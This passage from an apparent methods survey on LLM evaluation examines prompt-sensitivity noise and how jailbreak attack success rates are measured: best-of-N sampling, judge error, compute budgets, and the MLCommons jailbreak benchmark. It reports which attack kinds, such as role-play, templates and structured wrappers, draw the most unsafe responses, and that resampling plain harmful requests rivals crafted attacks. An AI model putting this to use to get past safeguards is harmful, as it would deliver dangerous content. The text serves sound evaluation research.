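| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on individual questions changed with rewording, even though its average accuracy stayed the same. Noise accounted for nearly half of GPT-5.5's observed instability and about four fifths of gpt-oss-120b's on GPQA (5.3 of 6.6 points). The instability left after subtracting noise probably understates the real effect, because noise adds less to the measured size of a change when the true change is large than when it is zero.

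The losses were concentrated in a few questions. After a similar correction, Mistral Large 3 lost an average of 47 points on the worst-affected tenth of the MMLU-Pro questions. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a tester can't use one model to identify which questions will be fragile for another. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering sharply reduced the instability but did not remove it.

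#### What repeated runs would settle

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that testers can measure this noise by rerunning the same questions with a different random seed. For Brittlebench's commercial models, repeated runs of the unchanged questions would show how many answers change without any perturbation. If 5% of answers differ between two identical runs, a flip rate of 5% after adding typos is no evidence of sensitivity to typos. To split the variance into all three parts, the tester would also have to repeat the perturbed prompts, because a perturbation may make the model's answers more variable without changing its average accuracy.

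Noise is a much weaker alternative explanation for the losses in accuracy. If 5% of answers change at random, equally often in each direction, the resulting change in accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points on 10,000 questions and 1.6 points on 200. A small benchmark therefore needs repeated runs to confirm a modest drop, but GPT-5's 9.32-point loss from typos is too large for noise of this kind to explain.

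According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more questions, prompt variants and runs reduces the error from each of these, but not the effect of fixed choices such as the scoring method. Testers have to vary those choices and report the results.

### Competence or scoring

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness mostly follows from how well a model can do the task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six classification datasets. They ran each example in 24 configurations, which included paraphrases, added noise, different worked examples and different temperatures (settings that control randomness). An example counted as robust only if all 24 answers agreed. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On film reviews, the models scored 95% to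 97% and gave the same answer in every configuration for 81% to 94% of examples. They conclude that robustness may need less separate attention as models improve.

Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that is nearly always right can rarely change its answer. To account for this, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare the results with a model whose errors fall at random, which would be consistent on only 33% to 54% of the film reviews. But any model will beat that baseline if some examples are harder for it than others, because its errors will recur on the same examples. Varying the temperature also adds sampling noise to the measure.

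The relationship is strong across tasks of very different difficulty but less useful for choosing between models with similar accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of examples and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had accuracies of 81.2% and 80.2% without added text, but GPT-5.4 had almost twice GPT-5.5's instability after correction for noise. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) found that different prompts for a single model working on medical records could also have similar accuracy but very different flip rates.

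Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, blame much of the reported sensitivity on rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format. The usual scoring method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the listed options. With this method, Gemma 2's score on ARC's harder questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma wrote its answer freely and another model judged whether it was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The judge made little difference on mathematics problems, where the matching program already recognised equivalent expressions.

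Brittlebench scores its open-weight models using option probabilities, so this criticism applies to it. A quotation mark or line break at the end of a prompt may lead a model to begin its answer with something other than an option letter, which would distort the probabilities even if the model knows as much as before. The results fit this explanation. Padding lowered the open-weight models' scores by between 5.4 and 21.6 points, but it lowered the scores of the commercial models, which wrote out a letter, by at most 1.9. The commercial models are also more capable, so the comparison is not conclusive.

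Even with better scoring, some answers change with the template. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions, and 52% of those from GPQA, were either right under every template or wrong under every template. The other 27% changed between right and wrong at least once, even with random sampling switched off. Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. Rigid matching can explain large swings in average accuracy, but not these changes in individual answers, because people did the scoring.

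## Attack success rates: when two numbers can be compared

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get an answer to such a request anyway. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. They use these rates to rank models by safety or attacks by strength. But there is no answer key for what counts as a success, and the rate can rise just because the attacker gets more tries.

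Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates make the same kind of mistake as comparing survival rates over different periods. If 65% of patients survive two years on a new treatment and 40% survive three years on the old one, those figures don't show that the new treatment is better.

### What a rate estimates

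Their threat model has three parts. The success criterion $s$ decides whether a response to a request counts as undesirable behaviour. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the harmful requests that the claim is about and how often each occurs. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, capabilities and budget. Together they define a quantity, the probability that an attack succeeds. For a system $L$ that gives one response to each request $x$, this is

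$$\alpha=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(s(L(x),x)=1\big)$$

Testers can't observe $\alpha$. They have a list of $n$ requests in place of the distribution, and a judge $J$, either a person or a program, in place of the criterion. The rate they report is an estimate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(L(x_i),x_i)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing two attack success rates. First, the quantities the rates are meant to measure must be comparable, unlike two-year and three-year survival. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity, so the requests must represent the goals and the judge must follow the criterion.

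A confidence interval addresses neither requirement, because it covers only sampling error. Sampling error can still be large. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from 41.7% to 58.3%, and many test sets have 150 requests or fewer.

### One attempt or the best of many

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list three formulas that researchers all call the attack success rate. Write $J_{i,k}$ for the verdict on attempt $k$ at goal $i$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. One formula averages over all attempts, and another counts a goal as reached if any of its $N$ attempts succeeds:

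$$\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{N}J_{i,k}\qquad\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k}J_{i,k}$$

The remaining formula counts a goal as reached if any of several attacks succeeds. Other papers report the success rate of the single attack that does best over all goals, which is like using the same worst wording for every question instead of the worst wording for each. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, some papers use the label "Top-1" for the first measure and others use it for the second.

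In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one, but the two rates were calculated differently. Their method had 392 responses per request in which to find a success, while the established one had a single response. If a request has only a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. The two figures therefore can't show which method is more effective.

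How much repetition adds depends on how the successes are spread over the goals. Suppose every goal succeeds on 5% of attempts. Fifty independent attempts then give a rate of

$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92$$

or 92%. Now suppose that 5% of the goals always succeed and the rest never do. The rate for a single attempt is again 5%, but it stays at 5% after 50 attempts or 5,000. If half the goals succeed on 10% of attempts and the other half never do, 50 attempts give about 50%. In general, if $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and varies from goal to goal, the rate for the best of $K$ independent attempts is

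$$1-\mathbb{E}_p\big[(1-p)^K\big]$$

so the average of $p$ alone does not determine it.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in an experiment on Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings, which differed in randomness. For the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but it gave others a small chance of success where they had almost no chance before. The average therefore stayed about the same, while many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

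Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore rival elaborate attacks. On another set of 160 requests, the smaller Llama 2 7B chat model gave at least one successful response to 50 to 83% of them with the wording unchanged. The best of 17 published attacks on that model had a reported success rate of 88%, also counting the best of about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different judges. But the original study compared its attacks with a baseline of one response per request, which made them look much more effective than a baseline with the same number of attempts would have.

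Repetition raises the success rate far less against some other models. Luo and Han sent 100 unmodified harmful requests to six models, with more attempts in each successive test. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded at least once for four of the models.

| Model | 5 attempts | 15 attempts | 36 attempts | 80 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 83 | 94 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 |
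| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |

The attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 was 5% after five attempts and 9% after 80. If every request had the same chance of success, the 5% rate would imply about 1% per attempt, and the rate after 80 attempts would be 56%. Most requests must therefore have had a chance very close to zero, so extrapolating from the average would have greatly exaggerated the risk.

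Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for such differences by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the chances of success. From 100 samples, they predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. The best-of-N rate depends heavily on the curve's shape. A Beta distribution with parameters 0.05 and 0.95 has a mean of 5%, like the examples above, but gives a best-of-50 rate of about 20%.

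### Requests that are not harmful

The choice of requests can also raise the attack success rate. The 160 requests in the 17-attack study were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, but the models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any attack. In some categories the figure was above 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests included questions such as how to use a dating app for adults. They judged that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something forbidden, so a model that answered "yes, tell me more" might count as jailbroken.

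For the same reason, a higher attack success rate for political requests than for violent ones doesn't show that a model is weaker on politics. The political requests may be milder. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets of requests were samples of what people send to the model, because the rates would then describe its behaviour in use.

### What judge error does to a rate

Suppose that 2% of responses are truly harmful, and that the judge catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will report

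$$0.90\times 0.02+0.05\times 0.98=0.067$$

or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the reported successes are false. With $t$ for the share of true successes that the judge catches and $f$ for the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the expected single-attempt rate is $t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every system, they distort the reported success rates but keep their order, as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. The order can change when the error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge labels 80% of the responses from each correctly, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of successes and flags 16% of failures as successes; on the second, it catches 90% and flags 30%. Knowing the judge's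 overall accuracy on each system is therefore not enough to tell whether the reported order is correct.

Measured attack success rates depend on the judge used to score the responses. Beyer and colleagues ran two popular judges on more than five million responses, and the success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, the success rates under a rule-based judge were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the order reversed under a language-model judge, with rates of 64% and 36%.

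Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger disagreement. They tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models with 50 requests. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model that followed written criteria. It ranked first of the eight under two of the judges and last under the third. They inspected the 50 responses selected for one of the models and found that 31 only reworded the request, without refusing or helping. Disagreement between judges doesn't always mean that one is wrong, since "did not refuse" and "gave useful help" are different criteria, but only the second is relevant to harm here.

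#### False alarms over many attempts

A judge's false alarms build up over many attempts, as bad paraphrases do in a worst-case score. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful response. If it wrongly flags 5%, it will count 92%, the same rate as in the earlier example of a model that gives harmful responses on 5% of attempts. A best-of-50 rate of 92% therefore can't by itself show whether the model is vulnerable or the judge has a 5% false alarm rate.

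Nguyen and colleagues also collected 100 responses from Llama 2 to each of their 50 requests, with no attack applied. With one response per request, the measured success rate had been 0% under all three judges. With 100, it was 100% under the refusal-phrase judge, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the language model. An informal manual review put it at about 42%. Much of the apparent rise was judge error or a loose criterion, but if the manual review is roughly right, most of the rise measured with the language model was real.

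*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automated judges against people on a larger scale. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses to attacks on four models, all of which one automated judge had already flagged as harmful. People agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement.) Four other judges often did little better than chance on these responses. Judges would look better on a complete set of responses, because this selection had removed the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. The result is still a reason for caution about best-of-many rates, since these count exactly the responses that a judge has flagged.

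#### Correcting the rate

Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommend multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In the worked example the precision is 27%, and $0.067\times 0.27$ gives 1.8%. This removes the false alarms but not the misses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found that the correction suited a classifier that flagged too much, but not language-model judges, whose main fault was missing harmful responses. A tester who knows both error rates can solve for the true rate:

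$$\alpha=\frac{\hat\alpha-f}{t-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

The estimated true rate is sensitive to $f$ when successes are rare. If the judge flags 6% of failures instead of 5%, the same reported rate of 6.7% implies a true rate of 0.8%. If it flags 4%, the implied true rate is 3.1%. For low rates, it may be easier for people to read every flagged response, plus a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

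### Equal calls are not equal computation

Attempts use resources, so a fair comparison has to fix how much each attacker may use. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures this in target calls, where each response from the model under attack is one call. Every black-box attack has to make such calls, anyone can count them, and companies limit them through quotas and account suspensions. The paper compares 11 attacks with up to 100 calls per request. On 200 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, one attack had succeeded on 60.5% after five calls and another on 43.5%. After 100 calls, the first had succeeded on 91.5% and the second on 96.0%. The first attack's early lead of 34 requests had disappeared, but the second's final lead of nine could be chance.

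Nguyen and colleagues obtained a sharper reversal by changing the number of responses and the way one attack searched for them. Both attacks used the same 50 requests, target (Vicuna) and judge.

| | Original rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 64%, up to 25 responses | 16%, up to 5 responses |
| Attack B | 32%, 1 response | 66%, 5 responses |

The choice of 50 requests can't explain gaps this wide, though Nguyen and colleagues ran each test once and do not claim statistical significance. The revised rules also cut attack A from five separate searches to one, so we can't tell how much of its loss came from having fewer responses.

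The revised rules also did not make the two attacks use equal amounts of computation. An attacker may run a second language model, or a private copy of the target, many times before making one call. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore count floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps, in *Risk Under Pressure*. Running a model with $N$ parameters over $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a response of 250 tokens takes about 4 trillion. If an attacker first does the equivalent of 131 runs over 100 tokens each, as in the most computationally intensive attack they tested, the preparation adds about 210 trillion. The number of target calls is the same with or without this preparation.

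One paper plots success against computation to find how much computation an attack needs to reach 50% success. On one model without safety training, three attacks all reached 100% within ten steps, but the one that used the most computation to reach 50% needed 6.4 times as much as the one that used the least (59.3 trillion operations against 9.2 trillion). The absolute figures are doubtful. By the paper's own formula and text lengths, a single run of the judge would take at least 29 trillion operations, three times the total reported for the attack that used the least. It is also unclear whether the judge's computation should count as the attacker's, because an attacker may recognise a success simply by reading the output.

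Measuring the computation an attack needs can reveal differences that its success rate doesn't show. With the most compute-intensive attack, reaching 50% success took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study as on the smallest. With the least intensive attack, it took less than three times as much, and that attack still succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model. The largest model is therefore much better protected than the smallest only against an attacker who insists on the most compute-intensive attack.

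Neither computation nor the number of calls is a suitable measure in every case. Outsiders don't know how much computation a closed model uses, and operations on an attacker's own hardware don't trigger an account suspension. Call counts don't reflect the length of the texts, the price or the hours people spend devising an attack. He et al. report calls to the attacker's own helper model separately from calls to the target, and found that no attack with such a helper needed the fewest calls to both models at every level of success. Combining the two counts into one total would have required weighting one kind of call against the other, and the appropriate weights differ from attacker to attacker.

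### Whether a defence can hold and what it costs to break

Some researchers reject fixed budgets when they test a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 language-model defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero. Like the earlier re-tests of image defences, this one gave the attackers large resources, because its purpose was to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence may rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it is beyond present technology, which excludes any defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

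A test that gives the attacker generous resources is the right one for a claim that no attack can succeed, since one verified success refutes the claim without any need for a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise don't apply their requirements to testing that only looks for examples of failure, since it doesn't measure anything. But a test with generous resources is little help to a buyer choosing between two defences that both fail. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks and benchmarks to suit each defence, and warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between defences.

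Two models can have the same attack success rate at a fixed budget even when one takes much more effort to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where analysts rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Suppose one model complies on the first attempt and another refuses nine times before complying. Both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, but breaking the second takes ten times as many calls and gives its operator nine chances to notice the attack.

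A test with a fixed attack budget gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to break a defence, because an attack that takes less effort may exist. Once somebody publishes an input that works, the next attacker needs only a single call. A limit on calls also can't be enforced on a model that people can download and run themselves. Results under a budget are convincing when the operator can enforce the budget and the testers adapted their attacks to the defence. If a developer claims robustness beyond that budget, testers should remove the limit.

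### What a reported rate must state

The details of the set-up can matter as much as the attack. Beyer and colleagues ran one established attack on one model with several reasonable choices of prompt format, text filter and numerical precision, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. A reader who wants to compare a rate with another therefore needs the following:

- the success criterion, including whether it requires useful help or only the absence of a refusal
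- the requests, where they came from and how the testers selected them
- the exact model, its system instructions and its sampling settings
- the attacker's access, and whether the testers developed the attack on the same model and requests that they used to score it
- whether the rate counts attempts or goals, with the number of attempts per goal and the rule for stopping
- target calls, helper-model calls and computation, each given separately and preferably as a curve
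- the rate for unmodified requests with the same number of attempts
- the judge and its version, whether the attack made use of its verdicts, and both of its error rates on human-labelled responses from each model and attack
- the uncertainty from the number of requests and from repeating the whole test

He and colleagues report a 96.0% attack success rate, and most of the details needed to compare it with other rates are available. The attack had black-box access to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0, used no helper model, and could make up to 100 calls for each of 200 HarmBench requests. It stopped work on a request at the first response that the judge, Llama Guard 4, flagged as harmful, and it got such a response for 192 requests. Comparing this rate with one from another judge would also require knowing how often Llama Guard 4 misjudges responses of this kind.

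## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark: a threat model with stated limits

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. The consortium tried to document every step of this adversarial test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) sets out the threat model, the choice of systems and prompts, the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates.

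The attacker in this threat model has black-box access, sends one text prompt and sees one response. The test excludes longer conversations, images, systems that use tools or act as agents, and attacks on the training data or the model's weights. A good result is weak evidence about these excluded cases. When Cisco tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them, with single-turn attacks more successful on some and multi-turn attacks on others.

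The testers used twelve known attacks, taken from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They chose the attacks using a taxonomy that sorts single-prompt attacks into eight categories and 17 mechanisms. MLCommons (2026) published the taxonomy in February, arguing that without one, organisations test different sets of attacks and can't justify their claims of coverage. Version 1.0 has at least one attack from each category but does not cover every mechanism. The judge could not score one attack properly, so the results cover eleven attacks and seven categories.

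For each attack, the testers picked the settings that worked best on three development models. They did not adapt the attacks to the systems under test, so the benchmark measures resistance to fixed, known attacks.

### The same prompts with and without an attack

The test starts from 264 base prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They come from the public practice set of AILuminate, MLCommons' benchmark for ordinary safety. The testers ran about 12,000 practice prompts on twelve systems and kept those that drew at least two unsafe responses. Of these, they took the 75 for each hazard that drew the most safe responses, and two reviewers chose 24 that were short, direct and easy to transform.

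Each system received every base prompt unchanged and then in versions rewritten by the attacks. The harmful goal, the generation settings and the judge stayed the same. The invariant is the safety of the response, and the score is the resilience gap, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced with version 0.5:

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

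The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. Over all systems and hazards, it fell from 88.92% without attacks to 81.35% under attack, a drop of 7.57 percentage points. Unsafe responses therefore rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Reporting only the 18.65% as an attack success rate would have credited the attacks with many unsafe responses that the systems gave without them.

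| Hazard | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

As with other net changes, gains and losses can cancel out in the gap. The gap also doesn't reflect the starting level. A system that gives harmful answers to half the prompts with and without an attack has a gap of zero, and so does one that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index that addresses the second problem by also scoring whether models answer harmless requests.

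The average over attacks hides large differences. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct overrides and small changes to the text reached only 12.0% to 14.9%, not far above the rate without any attack. An attacker who knew this would use one of the first two kinds, so the 18.65% average understates the threat even from known attacks. The benchmark also ran each attack in only one configuration. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple et al., 2026) found that, for two families of attack, the best single configuration failed on prompts that other configurations could jailbreak.

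### Smaller systems, larger systems and negative gaps

All eight systems are open-weight models, selected by number of downloads. The three smaller ones, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall gap of 7.57 points weights every system equally, the five larger ones must have averaged about −0.5, so the overall gap is not typical of either group.

Maple and colleagues call the difference between the groups preliminary because they tested so few systems. Two details weaken it further. Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the three smaller systems, helped generate the prompts for one attack and was among the models used to tune the settings of all the attacks. Maple and colleagues calculate a limit on the bias from the first use but not from the second. Gemma 4 31B is in the larger group, although the size in its name is exactly on the boundary. It had a negative gap,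 so moving it to the smaller group would reduce that group's mean from about 21 points to 16 or lower.

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Nothing like this was reported for version 0.5, when MLCommons found that none of 39 models had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations:

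- The system did not understand the disguised request and gave a harmless answer.
- The judge did not understand a disguised response and passed it as safe.
- The system recognised the attack and refused because of its form.

Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different practical consequences. If the system didn't understand the disguise, a more capable successor may understand it and comply. If the response was misjudged, the system offered no protection. If the system recognises known attacks, it is better protected against them, but it may also refuse harmless requests in the same form and miss new attacks. Maple and colleagues plan to test separately whether the form of the attack or the hazard triggers a refusal. Putting harmless requests through the same attacks would be one way to find out, because a system that answers them sensibly has understood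 the disguise without refusing it.

Prompt selection may also contribute. Every base prompt had drawn at least two unsafe responses in its plain form, but the rewritten versions did not have to meet this condition. Chance could also explain small gaps. With 264 base prompts, a baseline rate of 11% for a single system has a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points, and the gap for GPT-OSS 120B was only 3.3 points.

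### The judge and the human labels

The judge, a group of language models, scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization is how far the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement is how much it helps someone carry it out. A 2 on either scale makes the response unsafe, except for privacy and sexual content, where only enablement counts. A response that condemns a crime but gives usable instructions is therefore unsafe, and so is one that endorses the crime without helping.

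To check the judge, Maple and colleagues collected human labels for 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. The final verdict can be more reliable because different scores often lead to the same verdict. Each remaining response had only one labeller, so the reliability figures come from just 40 responses. The labelled set also has no examples of two of the attacks.

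Measured against these labels, the judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark. A judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would report at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe even if none were, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the rest of the benchmark's responses, many of which may have been plain refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the published results.

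False alarms could also explain part of the pattern across hazards. Under attack, the unsafe rates for all eleven hazards are within eight points of each other. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks disguise the request, so unsafe rates rise most for hazards where systems usually refuse. But if the judge flagged, say, 10% of safe responses to attacked prompts and almost none to plain ones, it would add about the same amount to every hazard's gap and make the rates under attack look more alike than they are.

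Each system also receives a grade based on its unsafe rate divided by a reference system's unsafe rate. Maple and colleagues expect this division to cancel part of the judge's error. It removes an error that multiplies every rate by the same factor, but false alarms add to the rates, which moves the ratios towards 1.

### What 24 prompts can settle

Suppose one system gives unsafe responses to 20% of the 24 prompts for one hazard. The simple 95% margin is

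$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{24}}\approx 0.16$$

or 16 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%. A system that answers all 24 prompts safely could still have a true unsafe rate of up to $1-0.05^{1/24}$, or 11.7%.

Eleven attacks turn 24 prompts into 264 responses, if every prompt goes through every attack. Treating them as independent would shrink the margin to 4.8 points, but versions of the same prompt are not independent. By the correction that Kaur used for related prompts, $m$ prompts with $k$ attacks each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between versions of one prompt, are worth about

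$$\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen here only for illustration, the 264 responses are worth 66 and the margin is 9.7 points. More attacks would hardly help, because the formula can never exceed $m/\rho$, which is 80 in this case. More prompts would.

Without an attack, pooling the eight systems gives 192 responses per hazard, but these come from only 24 prompts. The 1.56% for violent crimes represents three responses, so three more would have doubled it.

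The margins also assume that the prompts are a random sample of requests, which they are not. During selection, every base prompt produced responses judged unsafe from at least two of twelve systems, or 17%. In the test itself, only 1.6% of responses to the violent-crime prompts were judged unsafe. The systems used for selection differ from those tested, and some of the early verdicts may have been wrong, but either way the baseline depends heavily on how the testers selected the prompts.

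The evidence for the overall increase is stronger. Even if all the responses to each base prompt counted as one observation, the margin of error on the 7.57-point gap would be about six points. The increase on these eight systems is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen, at least for prompts selected in this way.

### Withheld attacks

Maple and colleagues publish the taxonomy, the scoring rules, the judge's stages and error rates, and each system's overall grade and gap. They withhold the attack names, the rewritten prompts, the code, the record of which attack went with which prompt, and the models and instructions inside the judge. Publishing these would make misuse easier and let developers train their systems on the test.

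The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the test. In February, MLCommons had called it a priority to have attack code that others could check and use to regenerate the prompts. To address this, version 1.0 proposes controlled review, in which authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the complete records. Goel and colleagues had already listed what an auditor should receive, including the judge's configuration and a log of every prompt and response. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is a useful check for mistakes but not an independent replication.

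Secrecy protects the test only partly, since the base prompts are public and the attacks come from known work. A developer who trained a system to refuse the public prompts would lower the system's unsafe rate when it is not under attack, which could even widen its resilience gap. MLCommons plans to use AILuminate's private prompts in future versions.

Other benchmarks withhold less. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, keeps its live questions private but publishes similar ones that it never scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results for each question, with exceptions where a benchmark needs them. MLCommons could publish a table listing only the system, a coded prompt number and the verdict for each response. Readers could then calculate how much reusing prompts widens the margins of error, without seeing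 any attack.

Maple and colleagues also withhold each system's results by hazard, for a different reason. Their rule is to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, and they can't yet calculate margins that include the judge's mistakes. The pooled hazard rates they do publish also have no margins.

### How much of the threat surface benchmarks cover

Even a flawless version of this test would cover a small part of what attackers can do. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues audited six other public benchmarks. They used language models to extract attacks from 932 papers and arranged 507 attack types in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's targets: harmful output, control of the system or its tools, private information, and disruption of the service. The six columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as input filters or the separation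 between a user's instructions and outside data.

The six benchmarks covered at most six of the 24 cells. None tested disruption of the service, although one published attack made models generate up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens. None tested attacks on a model's internal workings.

The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. Weighting cells by the number of attack types they contain raises coverage to about 80%, because both researchers and benchmarks concentrate on harmful output. Iyer and colleagues prefer equal weighting because a rarely studied threat is not necessarily a minor one. That is reasonable, but the number of cells depends on how they drew the grid. Five cells contain no attack types, yet two of the benchmarks test one of these, the theft of information through instructions hidden in outside data. The grid is therefore better for finding whole areas that lack a benchmark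 than for calculating an exact percentage.

The audit did not include the MLCommons benchmark. Judging by its threat model, version 1.0 would fall into about three of the audit's cells, all in the row for harmful output. An older benchmark, HarmBench, already covers each of these cells at least partly. The MLCommons benchmark's contribution is better documentation of a familiar kind of test. Testers with other threat models need other benchmarks, such as Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes closed models and multi-turn attacks but also keeps its test items private.

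### Claims the results support

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Known single-prompt attacks increased the share of responses judged unsafe across these eight systems. | Yes, on average. Three systems went the other way. |
| The three smaller systems had a larger mean gap than the five larger ones. | Yes, but this does not establish that small models in general are less robust. |
| Attacks produce harmful responses 18.65% of the time. | No. This is the judge's count, and its error rate on these responses is unknown. |
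| A system with a negative gap resists jailbreaks. | No. It may have misunderstood the prompts, or the judge may have misread its responses. |
| Systems under attack are less safe on violent crime than on hate. | No. Violent crime has the larger gap but the lower unsafe rate under attack. |
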